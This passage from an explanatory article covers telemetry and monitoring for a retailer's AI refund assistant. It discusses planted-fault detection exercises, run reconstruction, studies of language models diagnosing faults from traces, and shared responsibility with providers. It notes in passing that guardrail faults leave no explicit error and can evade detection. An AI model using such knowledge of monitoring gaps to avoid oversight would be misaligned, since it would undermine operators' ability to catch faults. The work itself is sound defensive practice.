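Suppose the retailer plants 20 changes and staff detect 14 within a day, a rate of 70%. The exact 95% interval runs from about 46% to 88%. The lower limit is the detection rate *p* at which 14 or more successes would occur only 2.5% of the time:

*Σ C(20, i) × pⁱ × (1 − p)²⁰⁻ⁱ = 0.025, summed from i = 14 to 20*

Solving this gives *p* ≈ 0.46. The upper limit is the rate at which 14 or fewer successes would occur 2.5% of the time.

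The result is good evidence that the telemetry detects more than a third of changes like these and misses some of them. It can't establish whether the true rate is 60% or 80%. The sample is also too small to confirm most improvements. If staff detected 17 of 20 the next quarter, a difference at least that large would occur about 45% of the time even if nothing had improved. Even 20 out of 20 would be consistent with a true rate of 83%. Narrowing the interval to about ±10 percentage points would take roughly 80 planted changes.

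A small exercise is still useful because the retailer can learn from each miss what to repair. If nobody noticed the missing run records, the retailer learns that its gap check doesn't work, whatever the overall percentage.

The interval covers only chance variation, and the choice of changes can matter more. A team that built the alerts tends to think of changes it built them to detect. Suppose that team proposed ten of the 20 changes, and customer service and an outside security tester proposed the rest. Staff detected nine of the team's ten but only five of the others. If the team had proposed all 20, the result might have been 90% instead of 70%. With ten changes in each group, a gap this large would occur by chance about 14% of the time, so it suggests bias but doesn't prove it.

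The retailer should report the two groups separately and take some changes from published incidents. Real attackers may still try something on neither list, so the percentage measures performance on known problems and can't predict how the telemetry will perform in the next incident.

### Reconstructing one past run

For the other exercise, someone picks a past run and gives its payment or conversation identifier to an investigator who didn't build the system and can't ask the engineers who did. The investigator has, say, two hours to establish what the customer asked; which model, prompt and passages the assistant used; which principals acted; why the application allowed the payment; and whether the money moved. "Unknown" is an acceptable answer and should score better than a confident guess.

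The retailer should not choose the test runs purely at random. About 1,429 of the refund assistant's 20,000 daily conversations have a full trace, so a random choice would leave the investigator with only the short record about 93% of the time. The test runs should include a payment, a refusal, a conversation that lasted several days and a run whose text the retailer has already deleted. The run with deleted text tests whether the short record and the saved policy versions are enough. Success on all five of five runs would be encouraging, but the 95% interval for the true success rate would still extend down to about 48%.

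The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI) recommends quarterly tabletop exercises, in which staff talk through an incident. It also recommends log analysis drills with measured response times, and simulated attacks that test detection. Tabletop exercises are useful for settling who may stop the assistant, but they are a poor way to find missing telemetry because participants can assume that a record exists.

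In *When Agentic Executions Fail*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested how well language models could diagnose planted faults from traces. They planted ten types of fault in five multi-agent systems, producing 250 faulty runs, and added 25 normal ones. The models received the traces without markers of the planted faults. The best model, DeepSeek-v4-pro, gave the correct fault type as its first answer in 24.8% of the faulty runs. When a fault had a specific location, the model identified both the type and the component 22% of the time.

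Its success depended heavily on whether the trace contained an explicit error. The correct type was among the model's top three answers in 24 of 25 cases when a tool failed outright, but in only 1 of 25 when a guardrail passed a request it should have blocked. When another model, Qwen3-14B, was given a normal run of the same request for comparison, its detection of oversized responses rose by 55 percentage points. A comparison run didn't help any model with the guardrail fault.

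The study didn't test human investigators, and stronger or specially prepared models might do better. The headphones trace contains no explicit error either, so the exercise should give investigators access to the separate copy of the policy.

### Coverage and readiness for release

Microsoft proposes three measures of progress. All of them are easy to calculate, and the refund assistant could score 100% on each while the altered policy went unnoticed:

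| Share that Microsoft suggests measuring | How the refund assistant could score 100% | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| AI systems that send logs and traces to a monitoring system | It sends both | Nobody tests the refund rate by passage |
| Releases that have passed through a standard evaluation | Every new prompt and package does | A wiki edit isn't a release |
| Abuse and security scenarios that telemetry covers | Records exist for each listed scenario | No alarm uses them, or the list omits wrongful refusals |

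These measures help find systems with no telemetry at all, especially in a large company that no longer knows how many agents it runs. But they count records and evaluations rather than the changes that were detected.

In *Can Large Language Models Generate Observability-Aware Code?* (Tao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), three AI models wrote online services from 200 specifications, and the researchers planned 1,615 infrastructure faults for each model's services, such as crashes and slow databases. Many of the services produced plenty of logs, but the logs contained an explicit sign of the fault in only 4.95% to 13.99% of cases, depending on the model. Those figures include services that never ran; among those that did, the range was 6.56% to 20.62%. The researchers didn't examine metrics or traces, which might have revealed more, and they tested technical failures rather than changes in AI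 outcomes. A wrong refund would probably be even less likely to produce an explicit error message.

An operator can add measures that count results:

- the share of outcomes in the outcome table for which staff detected a planted change in time
- the number of false alarms a month
- the share of sampled runs that an investigator could reconstruct

Microsoft's security article recommends that security tests check whether important attacks show up in the telemetry, and argues that observability should be a condition of release. If a team can't reconstruct an agent's run or detect a breach of trust boundaries from its logs and traces, the system "may not be ready for production".

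The main objection to this condition is that it delays useful systems, and a small organisation may never feel ready. The condition seems right for an assistant that moves money or sends data outside the organisation, because its first serious fault could occur on its first day. A team could release a lower-risk version sooner, such as one that drafts refunds for a person to approve, and remove the approval step once the telemetry passes both exercises. An internal search tool that changes nothing could reasonably start with less.

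### What to build first

The altered policy costs the retailer $2,000 if someone detects it in one day and $60,000 if it takes thirty. Suppose that, without any test, an accountant would notice the rise in refunds after 30 days. Using the detection times of the earlier tests, and leaving out the ledger's delay, the savings are:

| Method | Time to detect | Loss | Saving over the previous row |
|---|---|---|---|
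| Accountant's review | 30 days | $60,000 | |
| Daily total, three deviations | 12 days | $24,000 | $36,000 |
| Daily total, CUSUM | 5 days | $10,000 | $14,000 |
| Slice by retrieved passage | 1 day | $2,000 | $8,000 |

A spreadsheet can run both tests of the daily total, which together provide $50,000 of the possible $58,000 saving. The slice test provides the other $8,000 but requires run records, passage hashes and matched payments. If one such fault occurs each year, faster detection alone would justify spending up to $8,000 a year on the slice test. The records are worth more than that because investigators also need them to find the cause.

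A small organisation with an assistant like this could sensibly build in the following order:

1. An outcome table, with an owner for each outcome and a tested way to stop the assistant.
2. A daily CUSUM test on the ledger and a daily count of complaints.
3. A short record of every run, with versions, passage hashes and payment identifiers.
4. A change log that includes document edits, stored where the assistant's accounts can't alter it.
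5. A regular human audit of a few random refunds and refusals.
6. Slice tests.
7. Full text for selected runs, model graders and tests for changes in the provider's model.

The short record comes before the audit and the slice tests because nobody can create it afterwards. The order should change with the possible harm. For an agent that can send customers' data to outside addresses, an approved list and a log of outgoing connections should come straight after the outcome table, because a disclosure can't be undone. Rao and colleagues list cost and difficulty hiring qualified staff among the barriers to monitoring, so a small team may have to stop partway down the list. With the first four items, it could already notice a large change in refunds and look for the cause.

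### Dividing duties with a provider

CoSAI's *AI Shared Responsibility Framework, V1.0* (2026) proposes exactly one accountable party for each component of an AI system. Its worked example is an attack that gets past a customer chatbot's guardrails and exposes personal data from a connected database:

| Party | Accountable for | In the refund example |
|---|---|---|
| Model provider | The model's susceptibility to the attack; documenting known weaknesses | Supplier of the hosted model |
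| Platform provider | Keeping customers' systems isolated from one another | Cloud provider |
| Application developer | Guardrails, input checks and limits on data access | Retailer |
| Deploying organisation | Classifying data, deciding what the chatbot may use, and responding to incidents | Retailer |

The division of responsibility depends on the type of service. If the retailer bought a finished chatbot, the supplier would design the application and its safety systems, and the retailer would still govern its own data, settings and users. The retailer built its assistant on a hosted model, so it is also responsible for the application's design and safety systems. If it ran everything on rented machines, it would also be responsible for the model and the software that serves the model.

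The coalition's earlier incident guide makes the customer's side responsible for detecting incidents. That makes sense for refunds, because the provider can't see the ledger or know the retailer's policy. So the retailer has to detect wrong refunds even when a fault in the provider's model causes them.

The framework is less clear about highly autonomous agents. It describes accountability for agents that act alone within a domain as shared between the application developer and the supplier of the agent platform, which conflicts with its rule of one accountable party. An assistant that pays refunds up to $100 without approval could fall into this group. The retailer should specify in its contract with the supplier who is accountable, or take on the duty itself if it uses a free open-source agent framework.

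Assigning a duty doesn't give the customer access to information the provider keeps private. The retailer can test this part of the arrangement as well by sending the provider the identifier of one past request and measuring how long it takes to learn which model version and configuration handled it.

### Evidence that telemetry shortens incidents

Microsoft lists shorter detection and response times among the benefits of AI observability, but gives no data. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan et al., 2025) provides the nearest field evidence, covering incidents in Microsoft's services from June 2020 to February 2024. Engineers resolved incidents faster when automatic monitors had detected them than when people had reported them. Monitors sent 90.7% of their incidents to the right team at the first attempt, while 14.3% of the incidents that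 people reported needed reassignment.

This is a correlation, and there are good reasons to doubt that the monitors caused all of the difference. Engineers tend to build monitors for familiar faults. Many alerts also linked to a troubleshooting guide, and incidents with such guides were resolved faster. Monitors may also catch more of the brief faults that end without repair, which made up 19.7% of the high-severity incidents. The company withheld the actual times, so readers can't tell how many hours the monitors might have saved.

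The study offers less support for monitoring outcomes. People, not monitors, reported 38.3% of the generative AI incidents, compared with 13.7% in other cloud services. Of the monitors' alerts for generative AI services, 11.0% were false alarms, compared with 3.8% elsewhere. Invalid model output made up 14.5% of the high-severity incidents, and users often had to report it. The monitors were therefore weakest on the problems that most resemble a changed outcome, although they may have improved since 2024.

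Chen and colleagues didn't compare teams that had document hashes, identity records or linked traces with teams that lacked them. The retailer can run a small version of that comparison by giving two investigators the same planted fault, withholding the passage hashes and change log from one, and timing both. It would need to repeat this with several faults and swap the investigators' roles, because otherwise one person's greater skill could explain the whole difference.
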